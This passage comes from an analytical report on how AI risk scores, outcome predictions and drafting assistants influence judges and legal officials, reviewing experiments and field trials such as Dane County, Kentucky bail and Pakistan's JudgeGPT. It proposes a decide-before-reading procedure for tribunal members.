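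The measures in this section are hardest to apply to cases with no single right answer. Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. Rachlinski and colleagues argue that judges construct such figures case by case and have no stable "true" amount in mind. If so, it makes no sense to say that draft sentences are right 90% of the time, and neither the 69% benchmark nor the table of 1,000 appeals applies.

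Randomized anchors still work here because the comparison doesn't require a right answer. If judges who see a random 9 give longer sentences than judges who see a random 3, two shoplifters with identical cases can serve different terms because of a random number. That is unfair even if both sentences are defensible. Researchers should also report how widely the sentences vary, since a shared draft might make judges agree more. This could mean that they are treating like cases alike, or that their sentences have clustered around the same arbitrary number.

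A judge's reasons need to be checked separately from the sentence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. A judge could reach a defensible sentence and still sign reasons that overlook the best point for the defence. Independent lawyers who don't know which draft each judge received could check the signed decisions for such omissions without agreeing on the correct sentence length.

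## Experiments in which people were given AI advice on legal cases

Researchers have not yet tested how legal professionals decide cases after reading a full AI draft. Some studies showed legal professionals only a prediction. Others used AI-written text but asked participants for something other than a decision. The closest experiment was in the Netherlands, where legal experts decided appeals against traffic fines with and without an AI system.

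### Traffic fines at a Dutch court

A Dutch driver who disputes a fine for speeding or illegal parking can appeal to the public prosecutor and then to a court. A single court handles more than 50 of these appeals a week, and a paralegal spends about 20 minutes preparing each one for the hearing. In *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, Bex describes an AI system that he and his colleagues developed with a court to save some of this time.

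The paralegal uploads the appeal as a PDF, and the system produces an overview with the case number, the offence, the fine and the deadlines. It checks whether the driver met those deadlines and lists similar earlier cases, which the paralegal can open. It also suggests the most likely outcome, for example that the appeal is inadmissible or that the fine should be lower. This suggestion comes from a program that has learned which wording in past appeals tends to go with which result. The program doesn't apply legal rules and can't give reasons, so its output is a prediction rather than a draft decision.

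In *Justitia ex machina*, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024) compared an AI system's decisions with those of legal experts who used it and legal experts who did not. They found that using the system affected the experts' decisions.

Researchers can usefully compare the system's suggestions, the decisions experts make alone, and the decisions experts make after seeing the screen. Suppose experts working alone would choose the system's outcome in 70 of 100 appeals. If they choose it in 80 after seeing the screen, the system has probably drawn them towards its suggestions. If they still choose it in 70, but not the same 70, the screen may have changed some decisions without increasing overall agreement with the system. Two experts working alone would also disagree about some appeals, so researchers have to account for that disagreement before concluding that the system changed any decisions.

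Even a clear shift towards the system's outcome wouldn't establish anchoring. In an invented example, a driver named Mr Smit appeals eight days late because the prosecution's website was out of order, which he explains on the second page of his letter. The screen shows a missed deadline and the suggestion "inadmissible", and the paralegal agrees. She may have given the suggestion too much weight, which would be anchoring. She may have stopped reading when she saw the missed deadline, which would be automation bias. Or she may have read the whole letter and decided that Mr Smit could have appealed by post, in which case the system only counted the days for her.

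The finding that the system affected decisions therefore shows influence, but by itself it shows neither anchoring nor justified reliance.

The paralegals' opinions make the finding harder to interpret. Three of them tested the system during its development and told the researchers that the overview and the similar cases were useful. But they considered the suggested outcome useless without an explanation, and they read the arguments in the appeal themselves. Three opinions are too few to establish why the experts' decisions changed. The rest of the screen may have changed them, or the suggestion may have influenced people who thought they were ignoring it, as the dice influenced junior lawyers who mostly called the number irrelevant.

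The paralegals also had a good reason to pay attention to the suggestion. In their usual work, they could consult only earlier cases they had handled themselves, while the system could search all the cases in its database. Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022), a press release about a doctoral thesis on the same system, describes the suggestion as the most common outcome in similar cases. A paralegal who has always been stricter than her colleagues would learn something from the suggestion, and moving towards it could be justified reliance.

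It would be poor advice for Mr Smit, though. If most late appeals come without a good excuse, the most common outcome is "inadmissible", but the paralegal can't judge from that whether his excuse is good. According to Tilburg University, the system could not yet consider the relevant law by itself or work out the legal meaning of the facts in an individual case. Its suggestions could therefore be right in most appeals but wrong in the ones that most need a person's attention.

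A traffic-fine appeal is also much simpler than Mrs Dekker's 310-page case, and the experts had no written decision to edit. Manuella van der Put, the judge who wrote the thesis and co-authored the experiment, expected a later version to use earlier rulings to justify its suggestion and to assemble a draft judgment from standard blocks of text. That version would have been a much better test of how a draft affects the person deciding the case.

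### Advice with and without reasons

The paralegals objected to the missing reasons, and another of Bex's projects suggests that reasons matter a great deal. The Dutch police receive more than 60,000 complaints of online trade fraud a year. Some describe no crime, for example when a seller sent the wrong product by accident. In 2018 the police introduced an AI system that asks the complainant questions, applies rules drawn from the criminal code and police policy, and recommends whether to file an official report.

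Bex and colleagues from public management research ran an experiment in which more than 1,700 participants received AI advice that their case was probably not criminal fraud and that they should not file a report. Among participants who received no explanation for the advice, 40 to 60% filed a report anyway, compared with 20 to 35% of those who received an explanation.

Bex concludes that explanations increase trust. The explanations may also have increased anchoring, or they may have given people a sound reason to change their minds, such as learning that a late delivery isn't fraud unless the seller deceived the buyer. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to give some participants a bad explanation and see whether they followed it as readily as a good one.

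Real complainants followed the advice less often than the experiment's participants did. In an internal police evaluation, about 60% of the people the system advised against filing still filed, even though they had received an explanation. There was some evidence that they were angrier and more frustrated than the participants, because they had lost real money and wanted it back. An experiment with invented cases can therefore overstate how much people defer to advice, at least when the advice goes against their own interests. A tribunal member has no such stake in Mrs Dekker's benefit and may therefore resist the advice less.

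Police case workers saw the system's recommendations too, but without the explanations, because the developers had originally designed the system for the public. Researchers who observed the department found that the case workers ignored the recommendations but used the better-organised information that the system collected.

Bex thinks these case workers and the court's paralegals show that officials don't blindly follow unexplained recommendations. That is somewhat reassuring about bare predictions, but much less so about language models, because a draft decision always comes with reasons. If reasons affect officials as they affected the 1,700 participants, officials who ignored a suggested outcome might well accept the same outcome when two pages of argument support it.

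### Highlights and summaries

An AI system can also guide a reader without recommending anything. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and tested how well they could find relevant text in it and judge its quality. Each student received AI-highlighted passages, a one-sentence AI summary, both, or neither.

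Highlighting reduced the time students needed by 30%, while the summary made no difference to speed. Students who received both were faster than those without AI but slower than those who received highlighting alone, perhaps because they had more to read. None of the AI help measurably changed the quality of the students' work.

The experiment did not measure whether students moved towards an answer that the AI proposed, so it shows neither anchoring nor justified reliance. A one-sentence summary of a complaint could in principle anchor a reader's view of how strong the complaint is. The absence of a measured effect is weak evidence against this because the groups were small, with about 50 students each if they were spread evenly. Comparing two groups of that size gives only about an even chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40, the meta-analysis's estimate for anchoring after correcting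 for missing studies.

Highlighting also selects facts, as the opening paragraph of Mr Yilmaz's draft does. The students presumably saved time by reading the unhighlighted passages less closely. This did no measurable harm with the highlights they received, but if a model highlighted the attendance record and not the phone call on page 14, an officer might save as much time and Mr Yilmaz might lose his benefit.

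An earlier study by Milda Norkute and others more closely resembled the review of an AI draft, but it had only two participants, both legally trained employees. They checked AI-written one-sentence summaries of complaints for correctness and style. In one version, the software shaded the words of the complaint that had most influenced the model's summary. This cut the average checking time per complaint by 44%, from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler version, which highlighted any part of the complaint that also appeared in the summary, saved no time.

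The two employees said that the shading made them trust the summaries more. Nielsen and colleagues treat the time saved as one of the first substantial benefits found from AI in a legal task, and it may well be one. However, automation bias would also produce faster checking and greater trust. The shading directs reviewers only to the words the model used, so it doesn't help them find facts the model overlooked. Including a few summaries with deliberate omissions would have shown whether the reviewers had become more efficient or less careful.

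Two of the four researchers behind the law-student experiment, including Norkute, worked for Thomson Reuters, which gave them access to a model already in commercial use. The students saw output from a real product, which makes the result more likely to apply in practice. Testing a real product also gave the company an interest in a good result.

### Judges and risk scores

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019) reports an experiment that asked 340 American judges, all with experience of criminal sentencing, to sentence an invented defendant. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk score, a prediction of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. The judges' experience makes this experiment stronger in that respect than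 the one with law students.

When judges received risk information, relatively affluent defendants were less likely to go to prison, but the information made sentences more severe for relatively poor defendants, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

Anyone who looked only at the average sentence could have missed this. Suppose that without a score judges imprison 50 of 100 poor defendants and 50 of 100 affluent ones. With a score, they imprison 60 of the poor defendants and 40 of the affluent ones. The overall rate is still 50%, so the score seems to do nothing. To see its effect, researchers have to compare the change for one group with the change for the other:

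(60 − 50) − (40 − 50) = 20 percentage points

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the reason for testing all four combinations of wealth and risk information.

Anchoring doesn't explain the pattern well. If an anchor is above the sentences that poor and affluent defendants would otherwise get, or below them, it should move both in the same direction. A risk score also differs from a draft decision because a judge who reads that a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending still has to decide what that means in months, whereas a draft proposing 36 months already gives the sentence in months.

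The result also doesn't look like justified reliance on the score, because a score that is equally accurate for both defendants gives no reason to treat one more harshly and the other more leniently. One possible explanation is that the score shifted attention from blame to the risk of reoffending. A judge thinking about blame may regard poverty as a hardship that partly excuses the crime, but after reading a risk score she may regard it as a sign that the defendant will offend again. If the score already takes employment into account, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say risk tools commonly do, she counts part of the defendant's poverty twice.

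The exact size of such an effect is hard to establish with 340 judges. If they were split evenly among the four versions and each sentenced one defendant, there were 85 judges per version. With imprisonment rates near 50%, the margin of error for the comparison above would be about 21 percentage points either way. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only a very large difference, and chance often exaggerates the differences it does detect. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size, but even the direction needs confirmation from another experiment.

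A draft decision raises the same concern, but the problem is harder to see. A judge might treat identical descriptions of the risk a defendant poses as grounds for leniency in one case and severity in another. A court that checked only its drafts for bias would miss this, because the unfairness would arise when the judge read them.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments on advice in the public sector found a similar pattern outside the law. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted their other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

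The experiment tested only whether advice had extra authority when it came from a machine, so participants may still have given too much weight to both kinds of advice. Automation bias can occur even when people are no more careless with a machine's output than with a colleague's. A wrong AI draft that misled the tribunal member would harm Mrs Dekker even if a law clerk's wrong draft would have misled the member equally.

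A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and again found no special deference to the algorithm. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the advice made no significant difference to this tendency. Researchers call the pattern *selective adherence*, and it resembles confirmation bias. It differs from anchoring, which would pull people towards the prediction whatever the teacher's background. It isn't justified reliance either, because the teacher's background didn't make the prediction any more accurate.

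The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They again found no greater deference to an algorithm, but they did not find the earlier pattern of participants selectively following advice that fitted a stereotype. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This may have made them unusually alert to discrimination, or the earlier result may not apply to officials.

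None of the participants was deciding a legal case, and the predictions about teachers came with no reasons to check. Researchers could easily adapt the design by giving appeal officers the same draft refusal for Mr Yilmaz and for an appellant with a Dutch name, then comparing how often the officers open page 14.

### A drafting assistant for judges in Pakistan

In the largest experiment on judges and AI text, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts into three groups (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). The first group received access to JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second received the same assistant but only a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

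Judges were given access at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect the age or caseload of judges who choose to use AI. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models when the experiment began, so few in the third group would have been using one already.

Judges who took the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who took the general course. They used it mainly for legal research and help with writing. The training encouraged them to use it to improve and summarise text rather than to generate whole texts or answer broad legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

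Afterwards, judges with the assistant wrote judgments that contained more text that software classified as AI-generated. The researchers found little evidence that the writing had become worse, and on one measure it seemed slightly better. They also found little evidence of systematic change in how judges wrote about gender or religion. In districts where more judges had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved more cases and appeal rates fell slightly.

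These results are encouraging for JudgeGPT, but they show neither anchoring nor justified reliance. The researchers controlled who had access to JudgeGPT but not what it proposed. Two judges with similar land disputes could type different requests and receive different texts, each shaped partly by what the judge already thought. If the final ruling resembles the AI's answer, the judge may have followed that answer or may have already held the same view and worded the request in a way that led to it.

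Appeal rates don't solve this problem. Someone who loses a case appeals if she expects to win and can afford to try. She usually can't know that an AI text moved the judge from 65% to 55%, and a more fluent judgment might even make an appeal seem hopeless to her. The slight fall in appeals is reason to doubt that the assistant caused many obvious errors, but detecting a bias that leaves the ruling looking reasonable would take a different measurement.

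The researchers' logs could still help, because they show whether judges asked JudgeGPT to polish a finished paragraph or asked how the law applied to their case. The tool has much more room to shape the outcome in the second situation, since judges in the first had already written something of their own. A follow-up could randomly vary the order in which the assistant presents each side's arguments and then compare the rulings, which would come much closer to measuring anchoring.

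Mehmood and colleagues helped develop the assistant they evaluated. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which limited how freely they could choose among results, but an outside team should still repeat the work.

### The missing experiment

No experiment published in English yet seems to have had judges, arbitrators or asylum officers decide the same cases after reading randomly assigned correct or incorrect AI drafts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps even in the research on risk scores, including on how responses vary between individual judges and between courts. They excluded studies of AI document generation from their review. Relevant experiments may exist in other languages, especially since courts in China and Brazil already have software that drafts rulings.

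Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment in a large American city in which an AI tool removed details that could identify people and places from case documents before prosecutors made a preliminary decision on charges. The tool had no measurable effect. Its developers pointed out that there had been no evidence of racial disparities in that office's charging decisions beforehand, so there may have been no disparity to reduce. Because the tool only removed information, the experiment provides no estimate of how a proposed charge or a written draft would influence a prosecutor.

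A direct test would be difficult, but earlier studies have already done many parts of it. The Dutch researchers worked with legal experts on court cases, Skeem and colleagues recruited hundreds of judges, and the Pakistani trial randomly assigned access to an AI assistant. The table shows how close each experiment came to a direct test.

| Participants | AI output | Timing | Outcome measured | Result |
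|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, Dutch traffic-fine appeals | Case overview, similar cases and a suggested outcome without reasons | While handling the appeal | Decision on the appeal | The system affected decisions; the cause is unclear |
| Two legally trained employees | One-sentence summaries, with or without highlighting of the source | While checking the summary | Checking time and trust | One kind of highlighting cut time by 44% and raised trust |
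| 206 law students | Highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither | While working on the complaint | Speed, finding text and judging quality | Highlighting alone cut time by 30%; no measured change in quality |
| 340 American judges | Risk score | Before sentencing | Sentence for an invented defendant | Less prison for affluent defendants, harsher sentences for poor ones |
| More than 1,700 people in an online-fraud scenario | Advice not to file a report, with or without reasons | Before choosing whether to file | Whether they filed | More people followed the advice when it came with reasons |
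| Dutch participants, later civil servants, assessing teachers | Prediction that contradicted other evidence | Before the assessment | Whether they followed the prediction | No extra deference to an algorithm; selective adherence in one experiment, but not among civil servants |
| 1,559 Pakistani trial judges | Research answers and writing help | Whenever the judge asked | Use, cases resolved, appeals and writing quality | Specific training increased use; more cases resolved without a measured loss of quality |

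## What happened when courts introduced risk scores and drafting assistants

American judges have received risk scores in real cases for well over a decade, so researchers can use court records to check whether judges follow what a system proposes. On the whole, judges follow the scores less than the reformers who introduced them had hoped. Drafting assistants are newer, and the best evidence on them comes from the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan.

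### Bail in Kentucky

A judge setting bail decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and whether he has to put up money first. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm for this since the 1970s. In 2011 the state made its use mandatory, explicitly to reduce the jail population, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a summary of research on Kentucky and Virginia.

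A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined how bail decisions changed after 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The rise was larger among defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

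Statewide data cover many cases but have no control group, so both the rise and the fall have other possible explanations. Judges knew in 2011 that the legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and some may have released more defendants for that reason, whatever the score. Criminal Legal News reports that the law later gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that judges lost faith in the tool.

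Kentucky's judges received both a prediction of the defendant's risk and a recommendation. In a later paper on bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, the economist Alex Albright separated the effects of the two by using a change in the recommendations that did not alter the predictions. She found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions. Of all the research on risk scores, this comes closest to measuring the effect of a proposed outcome in a draft, because the recommendation added a proposal without new information about risk.

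A judge may follow an official recommendation to release a defendant because it protects her if he then commits a crime. This looks like anchoring even though the recommendation hasn't changed her view of the defendant.

### Sentencing in Virginia and unequal overrides

Virginia introduced risk assessment statewide in 2002, or 2003 by some accounts, after a pilot in the 1990s. Its sentencing tool recommended alternatives to prison for some low-risk offenders. In a policy brief that used Virginia as one of two case studies, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Their fuller 2024 study of Virginia found that judges often overrode the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time, according to the March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

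An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would override the recommendations to be more lenient, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges may have been biased against members of groups other than their own. Race could also be correlated with information in the case files that the researchers didn't have.

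Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some offenders because of real signs of risk that the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger.

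Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found unequal overrides in Kentucky too. Criminal Legal News describes what appears to be the same study but names Stevenson as the author. Judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if he was Black. They read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Anchoring explains this difference poorly, as it does in the vignette experiment where a risk score helped affluent defendants and hurt poor ones.

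### What an override leaves open

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode the risk scores, and the tools' influence shrank over the years. Simple automation bias would predict the opposite, with busy judges accepting whatever the system proposes, and doing so more readily as it becomes routine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and that the decline in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

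A judge can override a proposed sentence and still be anchored by it. The judge in Mr Visser's burglary case would have chosen 20 months on her own, but settled on 25 after seeing a note that proposed 36. A court's statistics would count this as an override, 11 months below the proposal, although the note had added five months to her sentence.

The direction of the proposals also matters. Both states wanted their tools to reduce incarceration. A judge who follows such advice risks a newspaper story about someone she released, so overriding it is often safer for her. The appeal officer with a draft refusal for Mr Yilmaz is in the opposite position, because signing is quick and few people will hear about a claimant who wrongly lost three months of benefit. The American records show that judges resist proposals that expose them to blame, but they are weaker evidence about proposals that suit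 the person deciding.

### Good and bad overrides

It is hard to tell whether a bail judge was right to override a risk score, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) addressed this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges.

In an invented example, a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and a lenient judge releases 85 of a similar 100. Six more defendants miss their hearing under the lenient judge than under the strict one. About 6 of the 15 extra people she released, or 40%, therefore missed their hearing, and researchers can use that rate as an estimate for people the strict judge would have jailed. This works only if the two judges would rank the defendants in roughly the same order.

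Some of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm, and others did worse. To find out why, the researchers looked at details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and an out-of-state address. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial. These differences are only suggestive because there were so few judges, but they mean a court can't tell how good its overrides are from their number alone.

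How good the judges and the tool are to begin with also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared real bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model they had built. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they put too much weight on the current charge. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But no judge saw the model's predictions, so the study doesn't show how many would have followed them.

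### The Dane County trial

The first randomized field trial of a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first reported on it in 2020, and further analyses appeared in 2023 and 2025. The court used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates a defendant's risk from nine factors. The judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. In every case, she could release the defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment.

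The trial covered 1,891 cases. When the score was available, the judge's decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time. Agreement alone doesn't measure influence, so a better test is whether her errors changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant change in how often she was too harsh or too lenient about reoffending, and this held across race and gender.

If the cases were split evenly between the groups, the margin of error for an outcome that occurs 30% of the time would be about four percentage points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. Some decisions may also have improved while as many got worse, which would leave the error rates unchanged.

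In a separate comparison, the score's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judge made without them, mostly by imposing cash bail unnecessarily. At least some of her resistance to them was therefore sensible.

### When the trial changes the judge

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge's willingness to follow a score changes with what she has seen so far. They define this responsiveness as the probability that she follows the recommendation when it differs from her own decision. Earlier researchers, including Albright, mostly treated it as a fixed trait.

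In their first model, a judge becomes more responsive the more often she sees a score:

responsiveness = baseline + a × share of earlier cases with a score

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and a is 0.4, and in 20 of every 100 cases the score recommends cash bail where the judge would have required none. If a trial shows her the score in half of her cases, her responsiveness settles at 0.4, and the score adds 8 cash bails per 100 cases in which she sees it. If the court then shows her the score in every case, her responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the score adds 12 per 100, so the trial would have underestimated the effect by a third.

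In an extreme version of the model, the judge ignores the score until it appears in more than, say, 60% of her cases, and then always follows it. A trial that showed her the score in half of her cases would find no effect.

In the second model, a judge may stop responding to high-risk labels if too many defendants carry them, because she can't jail everyone. A court-wide rollout shows her more of these labels than the trial did and makes her less responsive, so the trial overestimates the effect instead.

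In the third model, the judge loses trust as she sees the system make mistakes. Some mistakes are hard to see in bail cases, because she can find out that a "high-risk" defendant was harmless only if she releases him.

Imai and colleagues tested whether a score in one case influenced decisions in later ones and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that this kind of test reshuffles which cases have a score but keeps the overall share of cases with scores the same. The test therefore can't detect whether the judge responds to that share. The trial also had only one judge, so nobody could compare a judge who always saw scores with one who never did.

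Raji and Liu then used the Dane County data to simulate several judges. Changing how often each judge saw a score altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. They designed the simulated judges to follow the models, so the results show only what could happen if real judges behave as the models describe. The first model in particular fits Kentucky poorly, because the tool was mandatory there and its effect still faded. Growing distrust would explain the fading better, but so would the later change in the law.

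They propose randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges see scores in every case and others in none. This takes many judges, because with only two, a difference in their decisions may simply mean that one is stricter.

A court that tests AI drafts on every second file may learn little about the effects of using AI to draft every decision. Members who see several bad drafts in the first month may also check more carefully than colleagues who join a year later, after the system has improved.

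### Risk scores as of March 2026

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The Dane County trial supports this conclusion, but the older evidence is less clear. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration after courts introduced such tools were 0.63 times what they had been. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but if 40% of offenders went to prison before, about 30% would afterwards, which is not a small drop. A better reason to doubt the effect is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

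Nearly all of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools. Rejecting a score takes less work than rejecting a draft decision, so override rates for risk scores probably overstate how often judges would reject drafts of the same quality.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues reported their trial results in July 2026. The 1,559 judges were in three very uneven groups: 1,197 had JudgeGPT and the specific training, 180 had the tool and only the general course, and 182 had only the general course. Demand for the specific training was high, and the judicial academy asked for more places. JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It added ten passages from a collection of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes to each question, and judges could open the sources through footnotes.

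The specific training consisted of six evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the tool and took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

Training shifted judges' use of the tool from open legal questions towards polishing and summarising text, which should leave less room for anchoring, but the trained judges also used the tool far more. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges handed over substantial work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons, with little guidance. At that rate, 200 prompts would include 40 such requests and 50 would include 10. Even if training had halved that share, the trained judges would still have made twice as many of these requests as the untrained judges.

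The official statistics don't record each judge's output, so the researchers had to compare districts to measure the effect on caseloads. They looked at the share of each district's judges who received the tool and the specific training in March 2024, the first of three rounds. At the median share of about 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average.

The effect is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them would have resolved roughly 32% more cases while logging in about one and a half times a week. Perhaps the tool is that effective, or colleagues picked up better habits from the trained judges. Judges also volunteered for the courses, so districts with keen judges tended to have a higher share of trained ones. The researchers adjusted for each district's usual output and number of judges, but this can't account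 for other changes that affected those districts in 2024. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which is impossible for a share. The direction of the result held up in many checks, but I would wait for an explanation before relying on the exact percentage.

Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This drop of less than 1% is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes at once. The result is stronger evidence against a sharp rise in appeals than for a fall. It will take several years to see whether higher courts overturn more of these rulings.

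Judges in the comparison group also used AI. In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. Software classified about 15% of the text in their judgments as AI-generated, and the share was an estimated 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training. The trial therefore partly compares one AI tool with others, which makes any effect of AI on the rulings harder to detect.

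### Which results could reveal anchoring

Most of these results can't show whether JudgeGPT influenced who won. The number of resolved cases measures speed, and the amount of AI-generated text measures use. Appeals depend on whether the loser notices something wrong. The researchers had a language model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later opinions better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their ratings matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. But a clear, well-argued ruling can still adopt the outcome of a wrong draft.

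The test for biased language could detect influence in one direction. If JudgeGPT's answers had consistently favoured men, for example, rulings by judges with access might have favoured them too, but the researchers found little sign of this. If the tool pulled one judge towards a higher award and the next towards a lower one, however, the average would stay the same. Comparing how much awards vary in similar cases might reveal this second kind of influence.

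The chat logs come closest to showing anchoring. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Ferrari and colleagues read Brazil's rules as forbidding that question. Researchers could compare JudgeGPT's answers to such questions with the final rulings, but a match would not show whether the answer had influenced the judge, because the trial randomized which judges had access to JudgeGPT, not which side its answers favoured.

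### The withdrawn US rulings

In 2025, two US federal rulings contained invented cases and false quotations. Both are examples of automation bias, and they are the clearest public evidence of AI errors getting past a court's checks. Judges Wingate and Neals withdrew the rulings after the errors came to light, and both later told the Senate that the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review. The rulings therefore show that a review procedure can fail because nobody carries it out, but they provide less evidence about how well a careful reader would have done.

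Rulings that cite cases invented by AI don't show that AI changed who won. A judge may have decided to grant a motion before she received a draft that supported her decision with a nonexistent case. The false citation would then undermine her stated reasons, but it wouldn't have affected the outcome. Or the invented case may have persuaded her. Only a record of what she decided before reading the draft would show which happened. A corrected ruling with the same outcome wouldn't settle it, because by then her own published decision is an anchor.

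Two rulings are also too few to show how often such errors occur, and those discovered are probably the easiest to find. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but checking citations won't reveal that a draft with genuine ones shifted a percentage in the judge's decision.

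## Deciding before reading the draft

If the tribunal member in Mrs Dekker's case writes down 65% before she opens the AI draft, the draft's 45% can't have influenced her figure. Deciding first changes only the order of the work. In experiments, people who decided first gave better first answers when the AI was wrong, but they could lose that advantage once they saw the AI's answer.

### The procedure in Mrs Dekker's case

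1. The member reads the file before she sees any AI output, including a summary. She can then notice the pain clinic's letter on page 212 without a text steering her past it.
2. She records an outcome and the two or three reasons that decided it, for example "65%. Can't sit for more than half an hour (p. 212). Own doctor's notes agree." The figure stops her from later believing that she had been thinking of 50 all along. The reasons make it harder to write down a number without having read anything.
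3. She opens the draft, which the system has written without access to her note. A system that had seen the 65 might simply agree with it.
4. She lists the disagreements before settling any of them. The draft claims that there is no specialist evidence, and her note cites page 212, so she has to open that page again. This works against automation bias. She also lists whatever the draft has and her note lacks, such as comparable rulings, so that she doesn't merely defend her own figure.
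5. She decides. She may stay at 65, move to 62 because of the rulings, or adopt the draft's figure.
6. She records any change and the reason for it. A move to 62 "because of two rulings I hadn't read" looks like justified reliance. A move to 55 for no reason she can name looks like anchoring.

The first judgment is independent of the draft, but the file also contains the agency's 35%, which may already have lowered her estimate.

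The experiments below tested parts of this procedure, mostly on people with no legal training. None of them tested legal decision-makers with full drafts.

### When the AI's answer arrives

Many public bodies show officials the AI's assessment before they decide. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials confirm or modify its assessment. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

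The researchers imitated this kind of system in an experiment with 150 laypeople from Spain. Each participant judged three criminal cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass) from seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion. About half saw the AI's assessment of the defendant's guilt, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The others judged first and saw the AI's assessment afterwards. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

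In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first reached the right answer on their own, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But after the first group saw the assessment too, only 43% of them gave the right answer. In the other group, 34% gave the right answer when they confirmed or modified the assessment. Chance could explain the difference between 43% and 34%.

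Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who had judged first, 32 ended up right and 10 agreed with the AI, so the other 32 must have chosen the remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Anchoring would produce this kind of compromise, but so would a sensible response to an adviser of unknown quality. However, there was little reason to compromise, because seven statements all supported the same conclusion.

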